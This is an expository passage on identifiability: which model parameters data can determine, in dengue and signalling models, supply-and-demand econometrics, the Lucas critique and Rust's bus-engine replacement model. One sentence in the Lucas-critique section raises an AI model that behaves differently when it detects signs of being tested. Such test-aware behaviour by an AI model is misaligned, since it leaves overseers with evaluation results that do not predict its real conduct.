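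The number of equations is a poor guide to how long the global analysis takes. In benchmarks that Alsammani cites, a drug model with four states and seven parameters took about 400 seconds, while a cell-signalling model with twelve states and 22 parameters took about 40. Another signalling model, with fifteen states, did not finish in five hours. Kao and Eisenberg used differential algebra to prove their model structurally identifiable when the data included human cases and detailed mosquito counts, but the computation was too heavy for smaller data sets. For those, they calculated the rank of the Fisher information matrix. The rank was six, equal to the number of unknowns, which establishes only local identifiability.

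The Julia package also accepts only equations built from ratios of polynomials. Modellers can often convert other equations by adding variables, but a careless conversion creates ambiguities that the original model does not have. In one of Alsammani's examples, a quantity *C* grows at the rate *rC*^*α*, and the modeller replaces *C*^*α* with a new variable *w*. The package then reports that *r* is not identifiable, because the new equations allow *w* to start at a value other than *C*^*α*.

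Software can also give the wrong answer when a starting value is zero. *Identifiability investigation of within-host models of acute virus infection* (Liyanage, Heitzman-Breen and colleagues, 2024) uses DAISY on models of influenza inside the body. In the simplest one, infected cells die at a rate *δ*, the body clears free virus at a rate *c*, and the experimenter measures only the virus. The input-output equation contains *c* and *δ* only through their sum and product, so swapping them leaves it unchanged, as with the two rates of the oral drug. The paper reports that knowing the starting values makes this model globally identifiable. That is true if some free virus is present at the start, but the paper's equations start with none, and then swapping *c* and *δ* changes neither the virus curve nor any starting value. Alsammani warns that the software treats known starting values as typical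 numbers, which zero often is not.

### Flat and shallow profiles

A model that passes these tests may still be practically unidentifiable. Many biologists check for this with the profile likelihood, which *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) applied to biological reaction networks. The modeller fixes one parameter at some value, refits all the others and records the remaining misfit to the data. Repeating this for many values gives a curve, the profile. If we measure the misfit as the sum of squared errors divided by the noise variance, the 95 percent confidence interval contains every parameter value whose misfit is within 3.84 of the minimum.

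Structural failure makes the profile exactly flat. In the product example, any nonzero *a* fits the reading of 6 perfectly once we refit *b*. With practical failure, the profile has a minimum but does not rise far enough on one or both sides to bound the confidence interval. For the earlier function 1 + 1/*θ*, with a reading of 1.01 and an instrument error of 0.1, the misfit is zero at *θ* = 100 but only reaches 0.01 as *θ* goes to infinity, so the confidence interval runs from about 5 to infinity. Roughly 400 readings averaging 1.01 would give this interval an upper end, but no number of readings would give one for *a*.

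Exactly flat and very shallow profiles can look the same on a plot. Kao and Eisenberg's profiles for all six unknowns appeared flat until they zoomed in and saw the minima. The rank test helps here because an exactly flat profile would contradict its result. When Kao and Eisenberg changed one transmission rate and refitted the rest, the other transmission rate moved the opposite way and kept the product of the two roughly constant. The egg-laying rate and the loss rate of larvae also compensated for each other, along a nearly straight line.

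To see whether better surveillance would help, Kao and Eisenberg then used the fitted model to simulate four noise-free data sets. The first contained only weekly human cases. The second added daily counts of larvae, the third added daily counts of adult mosquitoes, and the fourth divided the adults into infected and uninfected. Even with the fourth set, the profiles of the six unknowns stayed below the confidence threshold over a very wide range. The mosquito data identified only the scale factor for the larva counts, which is of no use for controlling dengue.

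Independent measurements of the parameters worked better, but several were needed. Although the transmission rates trade off against each other, knowing *β*ₕ was not enough to estimate *β*ₘ, because the mosquito parameters could still compensate. To estimate *β*ₘ, Kao and Eisenberg had to fix *β*ₕ together with either the adult death rate or both larval parameters. To identify the whole model, they had to fix at least four of the six unknowns. These values would have to come from laboratory or field studies, and they vary with temperature, storms and predators.

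### One epidemic, two forecasts

To see whether this matters for public health, Kao and Eisenberg took two sets of values from the profiles and simulated a campaign that removes 10 percent of the larvae each day. The last three rows of the table follow from their equations and the rounded values they published.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito-to-human rate *β*ₘ (rescaled) | 14.15 | 38.10 |
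| Human-to-mosquito rate *β*ₕ | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Egg-laying rate (rescaled) | 2.03 | 0.13 |
| Loss rate of larvae, per day | 4.18 | 0.15 |
| Death rate of adult mosquitoes, per day | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Reporting fraction × population at risk | 1,547 | 1,625 |
| Basic reproduction number | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Larvae without the campaign, share of capacity | 34% | 52% |
| Larvae with the campaign, share of capacity | 33% | 19% |
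| Basic reproduction number with the campaign | 1.27 | about 0.8 |

In the simulations, the campaign barely lowered the epidemic curve with set 1 but ended the epidemic early with set 2. The results differ because removing 10 percent of larvae a day adds about 0.1 to their loss rate, and the two sets start from very different rates. In set 1 the rate rises from 4.18 to 4.28, which hardly affects the mosquito population. In set 2 it rises from 0.15 to 0.25, and the number of larvae falls by more than half. The reproduction number then drops below 1, so each infection leads to less than one new infection on average and the epidemic dies out.

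The case counts determine the reproduction number well. It stayed nearly constant along the profiles of both transmission rates, and Kao and Eisenberg consider it good enough for describing the outbreak and working out how many people to vaccinate. But it does not show which set is right about larvae. A rough field measurement of how long larvae stay in the water might, because the average is about six hours in set 1 and about a week in set 2. Many other sets would also fit the case counts, though, and data on larval survival alone would not be enough to distinguish them all.

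### Sloppy models

Many models in biology have loose parameters of this kind. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 models and found that in every one, a few combinations of parameters largely controlled the model's behaviour and the rest had little effect. Such models are called "sloppy". Their Fisher information matrices have eigenvalues spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, often across many powers of ten. The uncertainty in a combination of parameters is inversely proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue. If one combination's eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller than another's, its uncertainty is 100 times greater, and estimating it as precisely as the other would take 10,000 times as much data of the same kind.

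Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should focus on predictions more than on individual parameters. They had earlier found that a model of growth-factor signalling, fitted to all the data at once, gave precise predictions even though its parameters were very uncertain. Later authors sometimes overstate this result. *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism*, a recent paper on yeast, says that all 17 of the models they studied gave precise and valid predictions, but their 2007 abstract says this only of the growth-factor model.

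The advice is sound for some predictions and bad for others. A formula that Preston and colleagues give for linear models shows why. To find the variance of a prediction, we square its sensitivity to each eigenvector direction, divide by that direction's eigenvalue and add up the results. Suppose a model has two directions, with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01. A prediction with sensitivity 1 to the first direction and 0 to the second has a standard deviation of 0.1. If its sensitivity to the second, looser direction is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises about tenfold, to 1.

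In the dengue model, the reproduction number depends mostly on parameter combinations that the case counts determine, but the effect of removing larvae does not. Testing the model on more data from the same kind of epidemic would do little to reveal this, because both sets of parameter values would probably pass. Econometricians similarly ask which counterfactuals the data still determine when choices do not fully determine rewards.

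### Choosing the next measurement

If a prediction is too uncertain, the modeller can use the profiles to choose what to measure next. Each point on a profile within the confidence interval corresponds to a complete set of parameter values that fits the data acceptably. The modeller can run the model with each set and find where the predictions differ, because a measurement there must be inconsistent with some of them.

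Flassig, Migal and colleagues (2015), in *Rational selection of experimental readout and intervention sites for reducing uncertainties*, tested this strategy on a simulated network of four substances, A, B, C and D, with six unknown rates. Two parallel pathways lead to D, and only D is measured at first. None of the rates is practically identifiable, because activity in one pathway can substitute for activity in the other. The predicted amounts of B differ most across the well-fitting parameter sets, so B is the natural choice for the next measurement.

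Measuring B along with D improved some of the bounds but still identified none of the six rates. Adding either A or C identified two, while measuring A, C and D without B identified only one. Measuring all four substances still identified only two rates and left the other four undetermined.

Flassig and colleagues next simulated blocking a reaction by dividing its rate by 10,000, and compared combinations of a blocked reaction and a new measurement. Blocking one reaction raised the number of identifiable rates from two to four when they also measured D, but left it at two when they measured C instead. A perturbation is therefore useful only if the experimenter measures something that responds to it informatively. The calculation had predicted which combination would do better before anyone simulated the new data. In drug studies, the equivalent perturbation is giving the drug at a second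 site.

Flassig and colleagues also applied the method to real data from *Dunaliella salina*, a single-celled alga. They exposed the cells to a one-second pulse of light and recorded how the chlorophyll glowed. Their model fitted the recording closely, and 12 of its 13 parameters were practically identifiable. For the remaining one, the rate at which the cell renews a pool of electron-carrying molecules, the data set an upper bound but no lower one. Earlier researchers had drawn conclusions about the model's internal states from the same kind of recording, and Flassig and colleagues call those conclusions questionable for this reason. They identified several internal quantities that should help if measured, but could not measure them directly. Adding artificial measurements of either of two of these quantities, generated from the fitted model, made all 13 parameters identifiable. The real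 measurement would therefore be worth making if the model is right, but artificial data from a model cannot reveal an error in it.

Experimenters who cannot measure a new quantity can still choose when to measure the old one. Liu, Wanika and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient data collection for establishing practical identifiability via active learning*, developed an algorithm that compares the best-fitting model with versions in which one parameter at a time is set to the edge of its allowed range. It gives more weight to versions that fit well and selects the time at which their predictions differ most relative to the noise. In three simulated tests, it needed 6.4, 48 and 18 percent fewer samples than the next best method. An older rule, which simply selects the time when predictions differ most, is less reliable. In the second test, one version of this rule needed about 40 samples on average,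 probably because it kept selecting the same few times. Random times required 24 and the new algorithm 12. Liu and colleagues had fixed one parameter before that test because the model was not practically identifiable otherwise.

All these methods assume that the model is true, and a more informative experiment tests that assumption more severely. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, point out that different experiments depend on different mechanisms. A modeller who picks complementary experiments may pick one that depends on a mechanism the model omits. The model may then fit badly even though it fitted the earlier data well. This is a drawback if the aim is to estimate parameters, but the bad fit at least reveals a misspecification that the original experiment did not.

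### When the unknown is a function

So far the modeller has known the form of every equation and lacked only some numbers. Increasingly, modellers replace a term of unknown form with a neural network and learn its shape from data. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) extends the theory to such functions. An unknown function is globally identifiable if no other function could produce the same perfect data, whatever values the other unknowns take.

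An unknown function can be flexible enough to make up for errors in other parts of a model. Suppose a protein *X* stimulates its own production at an unknown rate *f*(*X*) and decays at an unknown rate *d*, so that *X*′ = *f*(*X*) − *dX*. If the true decay rate is 1 and the modeller assumes 3, adding 2*X* to *f* gives the same curve from every starting point. The data therefore determine only *f*(*X*) − *dX* as a whole. Loman and colleagues conclude that the known part of the model then contributes nothing, and that the modeller might as well have let a neural network learn the entire equation.

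With two proteins, the result depends on which one the experimenter measures. In another of their examples, each protein activates the other:

*X*₁′ = *f*(*X*₂) − *cX*₁

*X*₂′ = *X*₁ − *dX*₂

If the experimenter measures only *X*₂, eliminating *X*₁ gives

*X*₂″ = −(*c* + *d*)*X*₂′ + *f*(*X*₂) − *cdX*₂.

The data therefore determine *c* + *d* and *f*(*x*) − *cdx*. If the true decay rates are 0.8 and 0.3, then 0.5 and 0.6 fit equally well once we add 0.06*x* to *f*. The data still determine how *f* curves, but not its straight-line part. Measuring *X*₁ instead identifies *f*, *c* and *d*, provided that *d* is not zero and *f* is locally invertible and not a straight line. Loman and colleagues confirmed this with neural networks trained on simulated data. Their 25 best fits all recovered *f* when the data came from *X*₁, but gave a wide range of functions when the data came from *X*₂. Knowing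 the starting amounts of both proteins also removes the ambiguity.

A function can be unidentifiable even when it is the only unknown. One example is the system *X*₁′ = *f*(*X*₂) − *X*₁ and *X*₂′ = (*X*₁ − 1)*X*₂, with only *X*₁ measured. Doubling *X*₂ throughout and stretching *f* horizontally by a factor of two leaves *X*₁ unchanged. The measurements determine the values *f* takes over time, but not the scale of *X*₂.

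Sometimes a little knowledge about the function is enough to identify it. Loman and colleagues examine a predator-prey model in which the prey multiply at an unknown rate *α* and are eaten at a rate given by an unknown function *f* of both populations. If *f* could take any form, it could absorb the growth term *α* × prey, as the unknown function absorbed decay in the protein example. But *f* must be zero when there are no predators, and the growth term is not, so *f* cannot absorb it. With the corresponding condition on the predators' gains, counting both species identifies everything in the model, though counting only the prey leaves the scale of the predator population undetermined.

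A reward function can be an unknown function of this kind. If an observer lets it take any form, a change in the reward can offset a change in an unknown penalty that depends on the same states and actions, such as the penalty for effort that a delivery robot's designers assigned to each route. To separate the two, the observer has to know the reward's value under some condition, as the biologist knows the unknown function's value when there are no predators.

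## Supply and demand: why prices and quantities alone reveal neither curve

Economists encountered the identification problem in ordinary markets, where two unknown relationships together produce every observation. A demand curve gives the quantity people would buy at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity producers would sell. Each year's recorded price and quantity are the point where the two curves cross. Both curves may shift from year to year, so the points recorded over several years need not follow either one.

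In 1914 the American economist Henry Moore plotted price changes against quantity changes for several goods and called the results laws of demand. For crops, larger quantities went with lower prices, as expected, but for pig iron, prices and output rose together. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2025) describes how the economist Philip Wright explained the difference in a 1915 review. Rainfall shifts the supply of crops, so crop data lie close to a demand curve. Demand for pig iron, an industrial raw material, shifts with business conditions, so Moore's curve for it was probably closer to a supply curve. Wright pointed out that ironmakers who trusted Moore's law and quadrupled their output would not get the higher prices they hoped for.

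A small model shows what a line fitted to such data measures. Let *p* be the price, *q* the quantity, *y* consumers' income and *v* the effect of the weather on the harvest:

*q* = 20 − 2*p* + *y* (demand)

*q* = *p* + *v* (supply)

Solving the two equations gives *p* = (20 + *y* − *v*)/3 and *q* = (20 + *y* + 2*v*)/3. Suppose income and weather vary independently, and an economist who sees only *p* and *q* fits a least-squares line for quantity against price. Its slope will be an average of the supply slope, 1, and the demand slope, −2, weighted by the variances of income and weather respectively. The line is the supply curve if only income varies and the demand curve if only the weather varies. If they vary equally, the slope is −0.5, which belongs to neither curve. If income has twice the variance of the weather, the line is flat and price seems unrelated to quantity. With more years of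 data, the economist can estimate the slope of this line more precisely but still can't separate the curves.

In *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, Working (1927) likewise concluded that whether a fitted curve resembles demand or supply depends on which of the two varies more.

### Using income to find the supply curve

Suppose the economist also records income, and compares two years with the same weather, *v* = 0. In the first year, income is 1 and the price and quantity are both 7. In the second, income is 4 and both are 8. Income does not appear in the supply equation, so both points lie on the same supply curve. Price and quantity each rise by 1 between them, so the curve's slope is 1.

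The demand curve moved between the two years, so its slope remains unknown. A demand curve of *q* = 40 − 5*p* + 2*y* would cross the supply curve at the same point as the true curve at every income, including those in the two years. But if the government charged sellers a tax of 3 per unit when income is 1, the price would be 8 and sales 5 under the true curve, compared with 7.50 and 4.5 under the other.

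The calculation assumes the exclusion restriction that income has no direct effect on supply. The weather can identify the demand curve in the same way, if it has no direct effect on demand. Raising *v* by 3 lowers the price by 1 and raises the quantity by 2, so the demand slope is −2.

In real data, income and weather both change from year to year, so there may be no two years with the same weather. Economists therefore use income as an instrumental variable, or instrument. They divide the covariance of quantity and income by the covariance of price and income. If income is unrelated to the weather, the weather contributes nothing to either covariance, and the ratio is again the supply slope. The instrument has to move the price, because otherwise the ratio is zero divided by zero. It must also be unrelated to everything else that shifts supply. Econometricians also use exclusion restrictions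 to identify other unknowns, including how impatient people are.

Wright published this method in 1928, in an appendix to a book on tariffs. *The Econometrics Journal* reprinted the appendix, *Effects of a duty on price and output*, in 2025. The method uses factors that affect demand but not production costs, such as the price of a substitute, and factors that affect costs but not demand, such as the yield per acre. Wright used both kinds to estimate that a 1 percent rise in the price of butter would increase American output by 1.43 percent and cut consumption by 0.62 percent. For flaxseed the figures were 2.39 and 0.80 percent. Wright put little trust in the exact values, partly because the data included the First World War. Wright wanted to predict how much an import duty would raise prices, but had no data on how foreign producers and consumers would respond, which the calculation also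 required.

Weaker knowledge can still give partial identification. Suppose the economist has seen only the two points, (7, 7) and (8, 8), and does not know whether the supply curve moved, only that it did not move towards lower output. Any outward shift accounts for part of the increase in quantity, so less of the increase is due to the higher price. If we assume that the supply slope is not negative, it is therefore between 0 and 1. Abbring and colleagues note that econometricians have recently formalised this kind of reasoning.

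### The order and rank conditions

A model with dozens of equations is too large to check by drawing curves, so economists use the counting and rank conditions that Koopmans and colleagues worked out at the Cowles Commission. Franklin Fisher's 1966 book on identification extended these conditions to other kinds of restriction.

Under the order condition, if a system has *G* equations that jointly determine *G* quantities, an equation is identifiable only if it leaves out at least *G* − 1 of the system's variables. The market has two equations, so each must leave out at least one variable. The supply equation meets this condition because it leaves out income. If nobody records the weather, the demand equation does not meet it, because it includes all the remaining variables.

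To check the rank condition for an equation, we take the coefficients of its omitted variables in the other equations and arrange them in a matrix, with one row for each of those equations. The equation is identifiable if and only if this matrix has rank *G* − 1. For the supply curve, the matrix is a single number, the coefficient of income in the demand equation, so this number must not be zero. The supply curve for salt might pass the order condition but fail the rank condition, because people buy about the same amount of salt whatever they earn.

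In larger systems an equation can fail the rank condition even though every omitted variable has a strong effect. Suppose that butter producers respond to the price of cattle feed, *w*, and that producing more butter makes feed more expensive. Let *n* be the size of the population. Leaving out constants and random disturbances, the equations are

*q* = −2*p* + *y* + *n* (demand for butter)

*q* = *p* − *w* (supply of butter)

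*w* = 0.5*q* (price of feed)

The supply equation leaves out two variables, income and population, which is the number the order condition requires for three equations. But raising income by 8 raises *p* by 3, *q* by 2 and *w* by 1, and raising the population by 8 has exactly the same effects, so the second variable adds no information. The supply equation could be *q* = *p* − *w* or *q* = 2*p* − 4*w*, since both give an increase of 2 in *q*.

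A variable that shifts the feed price directly would solve the problem. If a good feed harvest, *h*, lowers the price of feed, so that *w* = 0.5*q* − *h*, the matrix for the supply equation becomes

| | Income | Population | Feed harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for butter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Price of feed | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Including the last column increases the rank from 1 to 2. Raising *h* by 4 lowers *p* by 1, raises *q* by 2 and lowers *w* by 3. Of the two candidate equations, only *q* = *p* − *w* predicts this rise of 2 in quantity; the other predicts a rise of 10.

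### Testing an exclusion restriction

The order and rank conditions assume the exclusion restrictions are correct. If an equation has just enough restrictions to be identified, the data cannot reveal whether one is wrong. In the original market, the two observed points also fit a supply curve with a slope of 2.5 that shifts back by 0.5 for each unit of income, perhaps because better-off farmers choose to work less. The higher price then adds 2.5 to the quantity and the shift subtracts 1.5, so the quantity still rises by 1. We need outside knowledge of farming to choose between this account and the original one.

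Having more restrictions than needed allows a partial test of them. If income and population both shift demand and neither affects supply, each gives its own estimate of the supply slope, and in a large sample the two should agree. If one gives 1 and the other 1.6, at least one restriction is false or the model is wrong in some other way, for instance because the supply curve isn't a straight line, but the test doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't prove that the restrictions are true either. Suppose the true supply slope is 1 and the demand slope is -2, and a one-unit rise in either income or population raises demand by 1 and reduces supply by 0.5. Either rise then increases the price and leaves the quantity unchanged, so both instruments give a supply slope of zero, and the estimates agree even though both restrictions are false.

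Wright relied on an informal version of this test. He averaged six estimates of flaxseed demand, each calculated using a different outside factor. The estimated fall in consumption for each 1 percent rise in price was less than 1 percent in four of the calculations and slightly more in the other two. The similar results are some reassurance that no single factor was badly chosen, though they would also be similar if all six had the same flaw.

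Modellers sometimes add restrictions by dropping variables whose estimated effects are not statistically significant. Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, accepts this as a way to improve estimates but points out that it does not help with identification, because an exclusion restriction requires the effect to be zero and an insignificant estimate shows only that it may be zero.

An instrument can also satisfy every condition but be too weak to be useful. If each unit of income raised demand by only 0.01, raising income by 3 would raise price and quantity by 0.01 each. With an error of up to 0.01 in the measured price change, the supply slope could then be anything above 0.5. More data can fix this practical problem, but it can't stop a weak instrument from magnifying small violations of the exclusion restriction. If income also lowers supply directly by 0.005 per unit, the weak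 instrument gives an estimated slope of zero, while an instrument that raises demand by 1 per unit gives 0.985.

Good instruments are scarce, so economists reuse them. Gallen, an economist at Purdue University, argues that a strong instrument with many uses is more likely to be invalid. If separate studies use rainfall as an instrument for harvests, migration and civil conflict, each successful study gives a reason to doubt the others, because rainfall may affect the outcome through more than one of these.

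### "Incredible" restrictions

By the 1970s economists had built models of whole national economies on exclusion restrictions. The FRB-MIT model of the American economy treated more than 90 variables as determined outside the system, and most of its equations contained no more than six or eight variables, so they easily passed the order condition. Sims called the identification of such models "incredible", meaning literally that it could not be believed.

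One reason was that modellers had specified the equations one at a time. Consumers decide together how much to spend on meat, shoes and housing, so in theory anything that affects demand for one belongs in the demand equations for all of them. Modellers had left variables out for convenience, and had treated many others as external by default, including export volumes and the central bank's discount rate, although the economy clearly influences both.

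Expectations were a deeper problem. A frost in Brazil that damages the coffee crop can shift American demand even though it has no effect on American tastes, because Americans who read about the frost may stock up before the price rises. The frost is then not a valid instrument for estimating demand. Sims acknowledged that identification could be restored by assuming that the frost affects demand only through the best available forecast of the price, but this adds an assumption about what buyers believe.

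Even that assumption may not be enough. Sims describes a firm that must hire in advance and can change its workforce only at a cost. If changes in demand are completely unpredictable, the firm's forecast never changes and it hires the same number of people every period, so an observer learns nothing about the cost of adjustment. An economist can learn how people respond to their expectations only if those expectations vary.

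Sims proposed starting with vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the past values of all the variables, without using theory to exclude any. *Christopher A. Sims and Vector Autoregressions* (Christiano, 2012) explains that this is enough for most forecasting but not for finding the effect of a particular cause, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates. Sims's system had six variables. The data give 21 distinct variances and covariances for the forecast errors, but the matrix that links these errors to their underlying causes has 36 unknown entries. A researcher therefore has to supply at least 15 restrictions to recover the whole matrix, and some to recover even a single column. This approach still leaves fewer assumptions to dispute than the older models did.

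Many economists responded to such criticism by looking for better sources of variation, such as natural experiments, in which an outside event comes close to random assignment. Sims had suggested that careful historical work might separate policy changes that responded to the economy from those that did not, and den Besten and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Tariffs*, do this for American tariffs from 1840 to 2024. They draw on major laws, international negotiations and temporary surcharges to pick out tariff changes that do not seem to have been responses to the economy, and use these as an instrument. They find that higher tariffs sharply reduce imports and also lower exports, output and manufacturing. Their approach is more believable than assuming that all tariff changes are external, and other researchers can dispute the choice of each episode. It still relies on the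 exclusion restriction, which fails if the same governments tended to change other taxes at the same time.

In a randomized experiment the researcher assigns the change by lottery, which removes any link with the weather, incomes or other influences. But the change may still work through channels other than the intended one. If a shop halves the price of coffee in randomly chosen weeks, customers may stock up, as they might after news of a frost. The experiment correctly measures the effect of a one-week sale but overstates how much more coffee people would buy if the price stayed low.

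### Which parameters a decision needs

Jacob Marschak, another Cowles economist, argued in 1953 that making a particular decision may require knowing only some combinations of a model's parameters. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls this Marschak's maxim.

A sales tax is a good example, and Sims uses one to make a similar point. If sellers in the original market pay a tax of *t* per unit, the price becomes (20 + *y* − *v* + *t*)/3 and the quantity (20 + *y* + 2*v* − 2*t*)/3. Suppose the tax has often changed for reasons unrelated to this market. The records will then show that each unit of tax raises the price by one third and reduces sales by two thirds. With an income of 1 and *v* = 0, sales are 7 − 2*t*/3, so the treasury can calculate that a tax of 5.25 brings in the most revenue. It does not need to know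 the slope of either curve, or to assume that buyers care about the tax only because it raises the price.

If there has never been a tax, the treasury has to work out its effect from the two curves. It can forecast the price from only the ratio of their slopes. The share of the tax that buyers pay is the supply slope divided by the sum of the supply slope and the size of the demand slope, which here is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. Doubling both slopes would leave this share unchanged, but to forecast sales the treasury needs the value of each slope.

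Structural estimation, which recovers the separate parts of a system, is most useful when no comparable change has happened before. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little. Gillingham and coauthors therefore estimated what Danish drivers want from their cars and simulated the market under other tax rates, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. The forecast depends on drivers' preferences staying the same under the new taxes, an assumption that Todd and Wolpin (2023) call structural invariance and consider critical for evaluating any untried programme.

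### When people respond to a change of government policy

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the equations in the large economic models lacked this invariance. People choose what is best for them given what they expect the government to do. If the government adopts a new rule, their best choices change, and so do the equations that describe their behaviour. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, and it applies even to an equation that fits past data perfectly. Lucas credited Marschak, among others, with anticipating it.

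One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new machinery. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had forecast the effects of such credits with an equation that treated every tax change as permanent. But governments often want a credit to be temporary, so that firms will invest sooner.

We can see the difference with a machine that costs 100 and loses 15 percent of its value in a year, when firms pay 14 percent a year for capital (the rates Lucas uses). Using the machine for a year costs the purchase price plus 14 percent, minus what the machine is worth at the end of the year. A 10 percent credit next year would also reduce the value of used machines by 10 percent, because they would have to compete with cheaper new ones.

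| Credit this year | Credit next year | Price paid | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100 | 85 | 29.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 90 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| No | One chance in five | 100 | 83.3 | 30.7 |
| Yes | No | 90 | 85 | 17.6 |

Introducing a permanent credit lowers the cost of a year's use from 29.0 to 26.1, a saving of 2.9. Suppose instead that firms are used to credits that last one year and return after five years on average. When such a credit begins, the cost falls from 30.7 to 17.6, a saving of 13.1. In Lucas's model, investment rises in proportion to the saving, so the temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method forecasts. Lucas expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller with realistic delays in investment, but still thought the true stimulus could be several times the standard estimate.

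Lucas proposes estimating what the credit leaves unchanged, such as how fast machines wear out and the demand for what they produce, and then working out firms' best response to each possible rule. This requires firms to understand the rule. Lucas saw no way to forecast how they would react to a series of unannounced, improvised measures. He also thought it might be impossible to work out what firms had believed about the American credit of 1962, because it had no precedent.

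Sims accepted that choosing between rules requires a model of expectations, but thought that governments rarely make such choices. Most of the time they adjust a tax or an interest rate under a rule that people already know, and an equation fitted to the past may predict the result well enough. How much the critique matters therefore depends on whether people see a measure as part of the existing rule. The critique is also a reason for caution about an AI model whose behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, since its test results may not predict what it does in ordinary use.

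As with the price of insurance, data on investment alone may not be enough to separate what firms expect from how strongly they respond to costs. If a credit leads an industry to buy 131 more machines, the firms may have thought the credit was temporary and bought 10 machines for each unit of saving, or thought it was permanent and bought about 45 per unit.

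## Replacing bus engines: what choices reveal about rewards

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied an investment decision in which expectations were easier to estimate than in Lucas's tax-credit example. Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. He mainly had to forecast how far each bus would travel, which Rust could estimate from the company's records. Rust assumed that Zurcher's forecasts matched the records, and inferred from his decisions what he thought an ageing engine cost.

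Zurcher supplied the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, including 124 engine replacements at an average of about 216,000 miles. Rust fitted the model to the 104 most recently acquired buses, which gave 8,156 monthly decisions. Replacing an engine cost about $9,500 for the newest of these and $7,500 for the 1975 models. Rust had no data on running costs or breakdowns, and the goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down would not appear in any accounts.

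Engines in the newest buses cost about 25 percent more to replace, yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust concluded that these engines' running costs presumably rose faster with mileage.

### A reward plus an unseen shock

If running costs depended only on mileage, the cheapest plan would be to replace every engine of a given type at the same mileage. But Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. Rust attributes this variation to things Zurcher knew that the records omit. For example, a component might have failed, a driver might have reported that the bus was running smoothly, or the workshop might have had no rebuilt engine ready.

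Rust represented this knowledge as a random shock *ε*(*a*) added to the reward for each action *a*. Zurcher sees the shocks before choosing, and the analyst never does. The state *s* is the mileage since the last replacement. The reward *r*(*s*, *a*) is minus the running cost if Zurcher keeps the engine, and minus the replacement cost and the running cost of a fresh engine if he replaces it. The long-run value of an action, leaving out this month's shock, is

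*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* E[*V*(*s*′)].

Here *β* is the discount factor, *s*′ is next month's state, and E averages over the states that could follow *s* and *a*. *V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s* before the shocks are known. Zurcher picks the action with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *ε*(*a*).

Rust assumed that the shocks follow a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel, with mean zero. It is convenient because the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is also Gumbel. If the variable for action *a* has its peak at *m*ₐ, the probability that it is below *x* is exp(−e^(−(*x* − *m*ₐ))). Multiplying these probabilities gives exp(−e^(−*x*) Σ e^(*m*ₐ)), which is a Gumbel distribution with its peak at log Σ e^(*m*ₐ). It follows that

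*V*(*s*) = log Σ e^(*Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where the sum runs over the actions. The probability of choosing action *a* is

*π*(*a*|*s*) = e^(*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ e^(*Q*(*s*, *a*′)).

Economists call this last formula the multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers call it the softmax. The equations for *Q* and *V* together form the smoothed Bellman equation. In the ordinary Bellman equation, *V* is the largest *Q*, and the log of the sum is a smooth version of that maximum.

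The model also assumes that, once mileage is known, this month's shocks don't help predict next month's. Rust admits that this is a strong assumption. For example, a worn part that Zurcher noticed in March but did not fix would still be there in April, so the shocks in the two months would be related.

To estimate the costs, Rust's program tried a set of values, solved the smoothed Bellman equation for *V*, and calculated the probability of the decisions Zurcher actually made. It then adjusted the values to maximize that probability. Assuming that running costs rise in a straight line, the estimated replacement cost was 11.7 for the newest buses and 10.1 for the 1975 models. These estimates are in a unit that depends on the spread of the shocks, which choices alone cannot determine. If Zurcher had the actual replacement costs in mind, one unit is worth about $810 for the newest buses and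 $746 for the others. Monthly running costs then rise by about $3.90 for every 5,000 miles in the newest buses and by $1.70 in the 1975 models. The standard errors are about a third of these estimates.

Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all. When Rust assumed that running costs rose in a straight line with mileage, a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 fitted the decisions better than a discount factor of zero, which would mean ignoring the future. The p-values were 0.03 for the newest buses and 0.05 for the 1975 models. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) repeated the tests after resolving some discrepancies in the data processing, and the p-values hardly changed. But when Rust let the running cost take any value at each mileage, the two discount factors fitted equally well, to every decimal place in the published table. So the evidence that Zurcher looked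 ahead depends on an assumption about the shape of the cost curve.

### The same model in machine learning

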